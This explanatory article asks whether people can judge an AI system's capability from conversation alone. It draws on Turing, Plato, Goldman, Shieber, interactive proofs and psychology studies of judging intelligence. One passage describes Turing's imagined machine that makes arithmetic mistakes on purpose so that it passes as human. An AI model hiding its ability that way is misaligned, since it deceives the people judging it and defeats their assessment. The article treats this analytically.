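# Whether people can judge AI capability from conversational impressions alone

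## What does it mean to judge an AI by talking to it?

A conversational impression is an opinion of an AI system's ability that someone forms by talking with it, without checking its answers against anything outside the conversation. Most people form their opinions of chatbots this way. They ask for a recipe, a letter to the landlord or an explanation of a tax rule, read the reply, and come away with a view of how clever the system is. The judge is the person who forms this view or gives a verdict in an experiment. The value of such views is partly a philosophical question, because the system may know more or reason better than the judge, and partly an empirical one, because researchers can compare judges' beliefs about a system with its performance on tests.

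### Language models and capability

Chatbots run on language models, which are computer programs that take in text and produce more text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a vast body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but early models of this kind had no explicit interface for following instructions, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of instructions with suitable responses, a step called instruction fine-tuning.

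Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3, which made the model follow explicit constraints in instructions more reliably. A modern chatbot's agreeable manner comes partly from people's ratings, so anyone who judges a chatbot by its manner is partly judging the effect of this training.

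Capability is what a system can reliably do on a stated kind of task, measured by its results rather than its manner. One lucky success is not enough to show it. The kind of task must be stated because a model has no general level of cleverness for a judge to observe. For example, a model may translate Portuguese very well but count the objects in a photograph badly.

Fluency is different from capability. A model can write a polished paragraph about medieval taxation in which every date is wrong, or give a correct proof in a clumsy, curt reply. Friendliness is even less related to capability, though it probably affects the judge's mood. Whether the system is conscious, meaning whether it has any experience at all, is a separate question with its own literature, and a judge can determine whether a model does sound bookkeeping without answering it.

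### Turing's proposal

The practice of judging machines by conversation began with Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

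Typing hides the players' voices and appearance, so the interrogator must judge by their words alone, but may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The players may brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Blind guessing would give 50 per cent, so he expected the machine to fool people fairly often but not always. Language models have since passed versions of the test.

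Turing's game measures likeness to a human being rather than capability. In one of his examples, the player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits about half a minute and answers 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he later describes a machine that makes arithmetical mistakes on purpose because perfect accuracy would give it away. The game therefore rewards a machine for hiding what it can do. An interrogator who noticed the error could not tell from it whether the player was a careless human, a weak machine or a strong machine imitating a human, and one who didn't check the sum would learn nothing from it. Turing also granted that a machine might lose because it thinks in a way very unlike a human's. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it would not matter if a machine could play the game well.

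Turing briefly mentions a variant of the game that is closer to what people do with chatbots. Without the woman, the game becomes a viva voce, the oral examination a teacher uses to find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner questioning the author of a sonnet that opens with a comparison to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the author answers that it would not scan. A winter's day would scan, but the author objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the author replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a stock of recorded replies would soon run out. The examiner is judging what the author can do rather than whether the author is human.

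Turing offered the example in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he thought one could examine the machine without solving the mystery first.

### What "conversation alone" leaves out

A person who judges an AI by conversation alone gives up four sources of evidence. The judge cannot use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or scoring rules, or check the model's answers by running its code, looking up a case it cited or redoing a sum on a calculator. The judge also cannot consider the model's track record, such as a year of handling a firm's invoices with few mistakes, or other people's reports, whether from a newspaper, a colleague or the company that sells the model.

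Someone who judges an AI only by talking to it can still draw on what they already know, which may be a lot. A chemist who asks about a reaction she has run a hundred times will recognise a wrong answer at once. She can also ask follow-up questions, set traps, ask the same thing twice in different words and notice contradictions.

In ordinary life, people's impressions of an AI come both from talking to it and from what they have heard about it. Somebody who has read that a model proved a famous theorem may well find its small talk deeper afterwards, and will attribute the depth to the small talk itself. Separating the two sources is therefore somewhat artificial, but without doing so nobody could tell how much the conversation contributed.

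To check whether an impression is correct, a researcher has to compare it with a ground truth, either an independently established right answer or measured performance. The person judging normally never sees the ground truth. This is a serious handicap, because people can't improve their judgments without learning whether they were right.

### Three questions and two kinds of verdict

People use their impressions of an AI to answer different questions, and an impression that helps with one may be useless for another. A company deciding whether to let a model answer its customers wants to know how capable the system is. Someone deciding which of two AI subscriptions to cancel wants to know which system is more capable. Someone about to act on a system's medical or legal advice wants to know which tasks it will fail on, and in particular whether it has failed on this one.

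The company needs an absolute verdict, a judgment such as "good" or "not good enough" that measures one system against the judge's own standard. The subscriber needs only a relative verdict, a judgment that one of two systems seen side by side is better. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote, mainly collects relative verdicts and uses the votes to rank models. A voter who declares both answers bad has given an absolute verdict, despite seeing two systems.

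A judge can rank two models correctly and still badly misjudge how accurate each one is. Suppose one model answers 70% of a set of legal questions correctly and another answers 60%, but a judge who has chatted with both estimates 95% and 90%. The subscriber can safely use the judge's ranking to cancel the weaker service, but the company would be making a serious mistake if it relied on the judge's estimates. Even the true figure of 70% would be of little use to the person with a single piece of advice, because it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

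### Calibration and discrimination

Research often uses two easily confused measures of a judge's quality, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. If a judge is calibrated, 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence turn out to be right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or strong systems from weak ones, regardless of stated confidence.

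Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and Anna estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. She says 80% every time. Her calibration is perfect, but she shows no discrimination because she rates the wrong answers as highly as the right ones. She could have done this without reading any of the answers if someone had told her the model's average.

Ben reads the answers and sorts them into two piles of fifty. He gives each answer in the first pile a 98% chance of being right, and 49 of them are. He gives each answer in the second pile a 62% chance, and 31 are right. He is calibrated too, but he also knows which pile to check. Clara gives 60% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one. Her discrimination is perfect because she rates every right answer above every wrong one, but her numbers are far off because they should have been 100% and 0%.

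Clara's fault is much easier to fix than Anna's. Anyone who knows the correct answers to a sample of the questions can tell Clara to read her 60% as "yes" and her 50% as "no". Relabelling can't help Anna, because her numbers contain no information about the individual answers. For the person with one piece of advice, discrimination matters most, but the company with thousands of customers can do without it for some purposes if its estimate of the average is sound.

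### Overrating and underrating

Someone who judges an AI by talking to it can overrate a fluent but weak system or underrate a strong one whose strength does not show. Overrating tends to come to light eventually, at least where the answers have consequences, as when code crashes or a court cannot find a cited case. Underrating can go on indefinitely. A person who has decided that a model is good only for letters and recipes will ask it for nothing else, and so will see no evidence that it can do more.

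Figures on everyday use suggest how common this situation may be. OpenAI publishes a monthly classification of a million requests to its chatbot ChatGPT. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 28.1% of requests were for practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring, and 21.4% were for writing, while 4.6% were for help with programming, mathematics and data analysis. Another 20.2% were for information, including recipes and shopping questions, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) cautions that the sample probably underrepresents business and technical use, because it omits company accounts and the coding agent Codex. People typically use large reasoning models for harder and longer problems, and OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports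 that even among business users, engineering and IT staff use these models more often than administration and sales staff do.

The strongest models can do things that few of these requests would reveal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models solved two open problems in black hole physics. They also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, one engineer asked Fable 5.2 for an operating system, and the model built one that boots on a laptop. It started from an empty folder and directed more than 1,000 subagents (helper programs that handle parts of a job) for eight days.

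Casual users see very little of this difference. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the model not appreciably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "for a thousand household uses" and reserves it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic also recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Two systems that differ greatly on hard problems may therefore be almost impossible to tell apart when asked for something simple, such as a recipe.

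Harder requests reveal more of an AI's ability, but the answers are also harder to judge. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 for an original research paper in his own field. On a first read, he thought the result was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, and no human, including Mollick, had fully checked the results. A second AI model acting as reviewer twice found problems that needed fixing.

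## Can a person recognise ability greater than their own?

An old argument from Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) holds that people can recognise an ability only if they have it themselves. Socrates and Critias are trying to define temperance, and Critias proposes that it is a "science of science", which would let people tell what they and others know and do not know. Socrates grants that this would be very useful, because people could then hand every task to someone competent. But he doubts that a person who had only this science could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

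1. A doctor differs from other people in knowing about health and disease.
2. To test whether a man is a doctor, one must therefore examine what he says and does about health and disease, and find out whether his words are true and his actions right.
3. Nobody can find this out without knowing medicine.
4. Therefore only a doctor can tell a doctor from a quack.

Socrates argues that temperance, as Critias defines it, does not help a person choose a doctor, because it includes no knowledge of medicine. The same argument applies to anyone who lacks that knowledge. He concedes that craftsmen can usually recognise others in their own craft. A chemist who asks a chatbot about a reaction she has run a hundred times is in a similar position.

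Socrates speaks as if people either have an art or lack it, whereas someone judging an AI often knows part of the subject. His argument still applies to each question separately. If the judge knows the answer, she can check the system's reply, but a correct reply shows only that the system matches her knowledge. If she doesn't know the answer, a correct reply would show that the system exceeds her knowledge, but she can't tell whether it is correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, writes in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, "It's hard to distinguish the grades above your own." He asks whether the best physicist of ancient Greece could have visualised Newton.

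The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. A patient who checks whether other patients recovered, or asks where the doctor trained, is rejecting premise 2, because she does not examine the doctor's medical statements. Someone who thinks checking an answer can take less knowledge than finding it is rejecting premise 3.

### Judging by results

Chess shows most clearly how results can reveal superior ability. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than its programmers. They could not predict its every move, or they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves, but they could predict that it would usually win. This is known on the discussion site LessWrong as Vingean uncertainty. As a player gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its moves and more sure of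 the outcome. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence and was told by his editor that no one could write it.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the idea to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary adult can know the best move and so can predict a perfect player. One reader objected that somebody could also predict Deep Blue's chess moves by working through its calculations on paper, but admitted that this would take too long to be feasible. A person who did this would be running the program by hand rather than outguessing it.

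A thought experiment on LessWrong shows that confidence in who will win a chess game does not come from forecasts of the moves. Suppose that in every position you give each legal move a probability that Deep Blue will play it, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Deep Blue plays a move only if it has calculated that the move offers better winning chances than every alternative, so an odd move from it probably has a merit you missed. RandomBlue plays odd moves only by chance, and you were right to think them bad.

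Now suppose a judge does not know whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue is playing. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, she multiplies her odds on Deep Blue by the probability of the observed move under Deep Blue, divided by its probability under RandomBlue. Both probabilities are *p(m)*, so the ratio is 1. The move doesn't change her odds, however strange it is, so she has to see how the game develops.

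Yudkowsky wrote in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) that the more a superior player's move surprised him, the more confident he became that he would lose. A reader replied in the comments that an opponent who moves at random is surprising too, but each surprise makes you more confident of winning. Surprise therefore tends to strengthen whatever opinion the judge already had of the player.

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI can be unpredictable without being superior to humans. *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page in Arbital, the online encyclopaedia he largely wrote, describes an AI that searches among options humans handle badly. People could fail to predict such an AI even if it were less competent than they are overall. According to the page, most anecdotes about programs doing surprising things fit this description. Some surprises do turn out to be skilful, though, as AlphaGo's move 37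 did in Go.

Sometimes a judge cannot recognise a good plan before it is carried out. Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that we lack and can use them to form plans that we would not recognise as successful. Its example is an eleventh-century household that wants to cool its rooms. The family would understand a proposal to bring cold water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know the physics that makes it work, such as the relation between a gas's pressure and its temperature. But if someone could switch the machine on, the family would feel the room get cooler within minutes.

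A person who only talks to an AI mostly sees proposals, such as a plan for restructuring her debts or a design for a bridge, and whether they work becomes clear only later, outside the conversation. Some results do occur within the conversation. A joke has succeeded if it makes her laugh, and an explanation has succeeded if it lets her solve the next exercise on her own.

A judge may also recognise good work without knowing what it is for. In an example from LessWrong, we find a giant alien machine and might infer that its builders were superhumanly intelligent, even if we could not guess its purpose. We would see superconducting cables, for instance, and understand that they carry power efficiently. But we could make that inference only because we know what superconductors do. The eleventh-century family would see a heap of metal, so an observer's own knowledge still limits how much design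 they can see.

### Judging by indirect evidence

Patients rarely see a surgeon operate before trusting her, so they ask where she trained and how her earlier patients fared. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem, and Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) set the terms of the debate. Goldman traces the problem back to Plato's *Charmides*. He considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot judge the question himself. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have his own reasons to think one expert's case is better.

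Goldman lists five sources of such reasons:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who assess expertise, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Someone judging an AI from conversation alone has no credentials or other people's appraisals to go on, and usually no track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. He argues that a novice can check a track record without becoming an expert. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outdoors there that day will be able to see the answer. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special knowledge or method, even if the novice has no idea what it is. Luck is an especially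 poor explanation where there are countless possible answers, as when engineers work out steps that land a spacecraft on the moon. A chatbot user could also record a model's predictions and check them later, but she would then be relying on more than the conversation.

Evidence of bias can be powerful. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A judge may know that a chatbot's developer wants to sell subscriptions, but that knowledge comes from outside the conversation, and she cannot tell from it which answers to distrust.

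Agreement seems easier to obtain, because she can put the same question to the chatbot several times. Goldman's analysis of agreement shows why this helps less than one might hope. Suppose expert X asserts a claim H. The novice should multiply his odds on H by the probability that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. If expert Y then agrees, the novice should multiply again by this ratio:

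P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y blindly follows X, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he does so equally often in both cases. For example, suppose X believes H with probability 80% if H is true and 20% if it is false. X's belief then multiplies the odds of H by 4. Agreement from an equally reliable and independent Y would raise the factor to 16, while agreement from a follower would leave it at 4. A chatbot that answers the same question twice is probably closer to a follower than to an independent expert, because both answers come from the same trained model and an error learnt in training is likely to recur. Contradictory answers are more useful to the judge, because at least one must be wrong.

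Goldman separates the statements in an expert's argument that a novice can check from the "esoteric" ones that he cannot. Esoteric statements usually make up much of the argument, so the novice can seldom judge it on its merits. But he can watch two experts debate. If one seems to rebut every point and the other never manages to answer, the novice has some reason to think that the first knows more. Goldman considers this evidence inconclusive, and he trusts quick, smooth delivery even less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too.

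A conversation with a single chatbot weakens even this evidence, because no rival challenges the chatbot's answers. The judge has to raise objections herself, and a beginner's objections are easy to answer. Researchers have tried to address this by having AI systems debate each other in front of a less informed judge.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) makes the most sweeping objection to Goldman's approach. Levy agrees that people use all five sources, but argues that using them reliably takes expertise that novices lack. To know whether agreement among scientists is strong evidence, a novice must know whether the scientists depend too heavily on one another, and the proper amount of dependence differs from field to field. Track records are also hard to interpret. If your new brake pads work, you know your mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether you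 needed them. Levy also expects well-prepared debaters to argue more impressively than genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. In his view, people mostly use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have to new sources, so the criteria help those who already trust the right people.

Levy takes his main examples from long-running public disputes, such as those over climate change and COVID lockdowns. These are unusually hard cases, and he acknowledges that disputes tend not to last where track records are easy to read. His argument therefore does not show that novices can never recognise superior ability. If a mechanic fixes a car that three others gave up on, the owner has good evidence of that mechanic's skill. But Levy's argument does seriously undermine judgments based on how well somebody argues, the only one of Goldman's sources of evidence that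 conversation leaves largely available. Levy mentions ChatGPT as a system whose success a layperson can observe, but he claims to observe only the difference between a working chatbot and one that produces obvious nonsense or nothing, a test that would not separate a good model from an excellent one.

How much a novice can tell also depends on the subject. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a domain "obvious" if outsiders can see whether its experts succeed. Axe-throwing is obvious, and so is aeronautical engineering, since outsiders can see that planes rarely crash. In a "subtle" domain, telling good results from bad takes expertise. Nguyen gives number theory as a likely example and says he cannot distinguish a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. Outsiders can sometimes assess a subtle domain through an obvious one that depends on it. They can see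 that nuclear reactors work, so they trust nuclear engineers, who rely on particle physics.

Nguyen calls a domain a cognitive island if it is subtle and has no such link, and suggests that morality and art appreciation may be islands. In such domains, people can choose advisers only by using their own judgment, so someone with bad judgment will tend to choose bad advisers, who then make that judgment worse. The same could happen with a chatbot. A user with poor taste in poetry may well think a model is brilliant because its taste matches hers, and asking it for more advice will not correct her.

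### Checking an answer one could not have found

Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but almost anyone could check the answer 83 × 97 much faster. In such cases Socrates's third premise is false, because the judge can confirm an answer without being able to produce it.

Readers sometimes sense superior ability from a text alone, perhaps because they can follow arguments they could not have written. In *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky recalls lending a friend a probability textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The friend compared Jaynes to a thousand-year-old vampire, meaning that he seemed immensely powerful. Yudkowsky understood the comparison because he had seen Jaynes demolish one supposed paradox after another that critics had used against Bayesian probability. But nobody measured whether their impression was accurate,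 and a reader who could not follow the mathematics would have had little reason to share it.

A judge can sometimes confirm an ability that he does not have at all. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a woman with normal colour vision tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts both behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, she can only guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right.

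A guesser has a 1 in 2²⁰ (1 in 1,048,576) chance of answering correctly in all 20 rounds. Even if the man initially gave her claim only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, 20 correct answers should raise the odds to more than 1,000 to 1 in its favour. He still cannot see the colours, and he has not learnt which ball is red. He knows only that she can tell the balls apart, which she could also do if one had a scratch, so he should check both for marks before starting.

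In an interactive proof, a "prover", who may be far more powerful and need not be honest, tries to convince a "verifier" with limited computing power. The verifier asks questions that depend on random choices and accepts a small, known risk of error. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains it with networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that two large networks differ in more than the labels on their points. The verifier cannot check this herself if the networks have thousands of points, so she secretly picks one at random, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, the prover can compare them and answer. If they are the same apart from their labels, the scrambled copy fits both equally well, and the prover has only a 1 in 2*ᵏ* chance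 of guessing correctly *k* times in a row.

In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how far this method reaches by proving that two sets of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which an all-powerful prover can convince a verifier with modest computing time that the answer is yes, while a lying prover almost always fails. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Modest" means that the requirement grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) These problems include many questions about who would win a board game with perfect play, provided the game cannot go on too long. A weak verifier could therefore satisfy herself that the first player can force a win, although she could neither find the winning strategy nor read through all its variations.

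The core of the method is a way to catch a lie about a very long sum. The prover and verifier first turn the problem into a claim that a formula, summed over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1, has a certain total. With 100 variables, the verifier would have to add 2¹⁰⁰ terms to check this directly. Instead, she asks the prover for the sum with the first variable left open, which is a short formula in that variable. She checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then picks a random number for the variable and asks the prover to justify the resulting value. If the original total was false, any short formula that passes her check must also be false. Two different short formulas agree at only a few points, so the random number almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend, about a sum with one variable fewer. After 100 rounds, no variables are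 left open, and the verifier can calculate the last value herself. Shamir's full proof needs further steps to keep the formulas short.

The verifier needs only arithmetic and random numbers, so the theorem shows that a judge doesn't always have to match the ability she is checking. But it covers only problems with exact answers and a prover who follows a strict procedure, so it provides no such test for a legal strategy or a biography.

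### Conversation as a proof

Shieber applies the idea to Turing's test to answer the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible turn of every conversation up to an hour long. The machine would talk as well as a person but would only be looking up its replies, so Block concluded that sensible conversation cannot by itself prove intelligence.

Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible, but argues that conversation could expose any version that could physically exist. His argument starts with sampling. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning. If a judge picks *k* lines at random, the chance that the machine responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them is below *e*^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 lines and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A judge can therefore infer a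 general ability from a sample, with a risk of error that shrinks very quickly as the sample grows.

The second part is about storage. The table that the machine needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, because the number of possible conversations does. Shieber estimates that the accessible universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, which he considers generous. At about one bit of information per character of English, the table would exceed that limit after roughly 670 characters, or 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute. If his estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge would still need only about 800 words.

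This supports Turing's hope that an oral examination could expose a student who had learnt the subject parrot fashion, at least if the student had memorised only complete replies. A language model is not such a table, because it could combine memorised material with some skill at adapting it, and Shieber's calculation does not show how much of each it has. He also offers the interactive proof as an analogy rather than a formal result, and claims only to have answered Block's objection, not to have shown that the test proves intelligence.

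People also face a limit when they try to recognise ability greater than their own. The judge in Shieber's argument must decide whether each reply is sensible, which any fluent speaker can do because they can hold a sensible conversation themselves. But a judge who must decide whether a system reasons about tax law better than she does may be unable to score even one reply, in which case reading more replies will not help.

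Ordinary conversation with a chatbot rarely resembles the test with the two balls. The colour-blind man knows the correct answer in every round because he did the swapping himself, and the coin toss ensures that the woman cannot have learnt the answers beforehand. People usually ask a chatbot something because they do not know the answer, and the question is often a common one that may have appeared in the model's training data.

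The man also knows exactly how often a guesser would succeed. Nobody knows this for open-ended questions, where a wrong answer may look just as good as a right one. Suppose a weak but fluent system can satisfy a particular judge 95% of the time. It then has about a 36% chance of satisfying her 20 times in a row, compared with one in a million for the guesser with the balls. She would need about 270 satisfactory answers in a row to be as certain as the man, even if each answer were an independent test.

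She also cannot pass on any proof she obtains. If the man filmed all 20 rounds, a stranger would learn nothing from the film, because the two could have agreed on the swaps in advance. Shieber notes that conversations have the same weakness. A presenter who asks only questions that the program handles well can produce an impressive transcript, which computer scientists call a "cooked demo". Someone who sees a brilliant chatbot reply on social media does not know how the poster chose the question or how many poor replies came before it.

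Even a judge who asks the questions herself may be mistaken about whose ability she has seen. Shieber describes a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Block had earlier described a man who plays two chess grandmasters at the same time and copies each one's moves against the other. Each grandmaster faces excellent chess, but the man need not understand any of it. Similarly, when a chatbot reproduces a passage from a good textbook, a judge who has never read the book may credit the chatbot with the textbook author's reasoning.

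## How well do people judge one another's ability from talk?

People generally judge one another's ability from talk only slightly better than chance, and they often feel better informed than they are. Psychologists can check these judgments against the speaker's intelligence test scores or later grades. Their experiments provide a baseline for judgments of AI, since anyone who talks to a chatbot brings habits formed by talking to people.

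### Strangers on video and on dates

Most of these experiments report a correlation, a number *r* between −1 and 1. If *r* is 1, ratings and test scores rise perfectly in step. If *r* is 0, the ratings are no guide to the scores. Suppose you pick two strangers at random and bet that the one with the higher rating also has the higher test score. If ratings and scores follow bell curves, you win with probability

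1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

A correlation of 0.3 wins the bet about 60% of the time, and a correlation of 0.6 about 70%.

Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive*, gave 88 young men eight tests of cognitive ability, then filmed them reading newspaper headlines aloud, miming a word and trying to make the experimenter laugh within 30 seconds. Sixteen women watched the clips and rated the men's intelligence. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the test results, enough to pick the higher scorer of two men 61% of the time. For one rater, the estimated correlation was only 0.22, which lowers that figure to 57%. Averaging helps because the raters' individual errors partly cancel out, a benefit that someone judging a chatbot on their own doesn't get.

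People judged intelligence less accurately from live conversation. In the second part of the research, 763 psychology students in Queensland went on three-minute speed dates and rated each partner's intelligence. The ratings correlated at 0.08 with the partners' scores on a vocabulary test, or 0.12 after averaging across partners, which is enough to win the bet only 53% or 54% of the time. The comparison with the videos is not quite fair, because a 20-word vocabulary test measures intelligence less well than eight different tests do, and first-year students at one university probably differ less than strangers in general. Small talk may also reveal less than a demanding task. The men on video had to read out headlines such as "Compensation payments lead US diocese into bankruptcy", some of which contained foreign words.

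Judges also rely on uninformative cues. The women tended to judge the funnier men more intelligent, but Driebe and colleagues found no reliable relation between how funny a man seemed and his test scores. They also cite earlier work by D'Arcy Reynolds and Robert Gifford, in which fluent speakers seemed more intelligent but did not score higher.

Gifford and Reynolds (2001), in *The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence*, compared 13 features of people's speech and behaviour with the speakers' test scores and with observers' ratings. Five features accounted for nearly half of the variation in test scores. An observer who weighted those five perfectly could have reached a correlation of almost 0.7, at least for that group of speakers, so the speakers' behaviour contained far more information about their scores than observers usually notice. Most of the useful information was in the sound, and observers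 who only listened were more accurate than those who could also see the speaker.

Some people judge intelligence better than others. In *The good judge of intelligence* (2026), by Christoph Heine and colleagues, 198 people watched one-minute clips of 50 strangers doing tasks such as reading out a weather report or explaining the word "symmetry". Hedrih (2026), in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*, reports that the best judges relied heavily on the articulation, content and vocabulary of the strangers' speech. Judges who were more intelligent or better at reading emotions were more accurate. Empathy, openness and gender made no difference.

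RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence* reports a correlation of about 0.21 between judges' own intelligence and their accuracy, which accounts for only about 4% of the differences in accuracy between judges. This link is much weaker than Socrates's argument that only a doctor can recognise a doctor might suggest, but rating a stranger's intelligence on a five-point scale is a much cruder task than checking a diagnosis. The strangers were also presumably within the range of ability that the judges meet in ordinary life, so the result may not hold for a speaker far above the judge's level.

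### Interviews with random answers

Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, found that a longer conversation can make judgments worse, even when the judge can ask her own questions. They recruited 76 Carnegie Mellon University students as interviewers and hired five others as interviewees. Each interviewer questioned one interviewee for 20 minutes, learnt that student's earlier grade point average (GPA), and then predicted the student's GPA for a particular semester. The experimenters described earlier GPA as the best statistical predictor at that university. Most of the interviewers then made a second prediction, about a student they had not met, from background information and earlier GPA alone.

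The experimenters assigned the interviewers at random to three conditions:

- In the "natural" condition, 25 interviewers could ask whatever they liked.
- In the "accurate" condition, 25 interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and the interviewees answered truthfully.
- In the "random" condition, 26 interviewers had the same restriction, but after the break the interviewees secretly followed a rule that ignored what the question meant.

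The rule used the first letters of the last two words in the question. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet (A to M or N to Z), the interviewee said yes, and otherwise no. A student following it would answer yes to both "Do you get good grades?" and "Do you get bad grades?" The rule keeps the two answers fairly balanced. If a share *p* of the words begin with a letter from A to M, the chance of a yes is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so even when *p* is 70%, only 58% of the answers are yes.

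Some interviewees worried that the interviewers would see through this, but the random interviews went much like the others. Afterwards, the interviewers rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Condition | Correlation of predicted with actual GPA | "I am able to infer a lot about this person" | "I got information that was valuable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.20 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
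| Natural | 0.29 | 2.80 | 3.12 |
| Random | 0.42 | 2.85 | 3.31 |

The differences between the conditions are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that random answers help. But the interviewers who received random answers felt as well informed as the others. Across all three conditions, predictions made after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with actual grades, compared with 0.61 for the same people's predictions about students they had not met. Earlier GPA alone had a correlation of 0.65 with the grades of the interviewed students, so the interviewers would have done much better to give the GPA they had been shown as their prediction.

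Dana and colleagues attribute interviewers' confidence to sensemaking, people's ability to fit almost anything a speaker says into a coherent story. If an answer doesn't fit an interviewer's impression, she can adjust the impression or keep asking questions until the answers fit. In one real case, a job candidate who had the wrong time arrived 25 minutes late, thinking she was early, and the panel offered her the job on the spot. One interviewer later praised her for staying composed despite being late, when in fact she was calm because she didn't know she was late. The panel could just as easily have taken her calm for arrogance, and none of their questions tested either interpretation.

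They attribute the loss of accuracy to dilution, in which irrelevant information makes people rely less on good information. Suppose an interviewer knows that two students both have a 3.3 average. She predicts 2.9 for the one she finds vague and disorganised, and 3.6 for the one she finds charming. If vagueness and charm have little to do with grades, both adjustments mostly add error.

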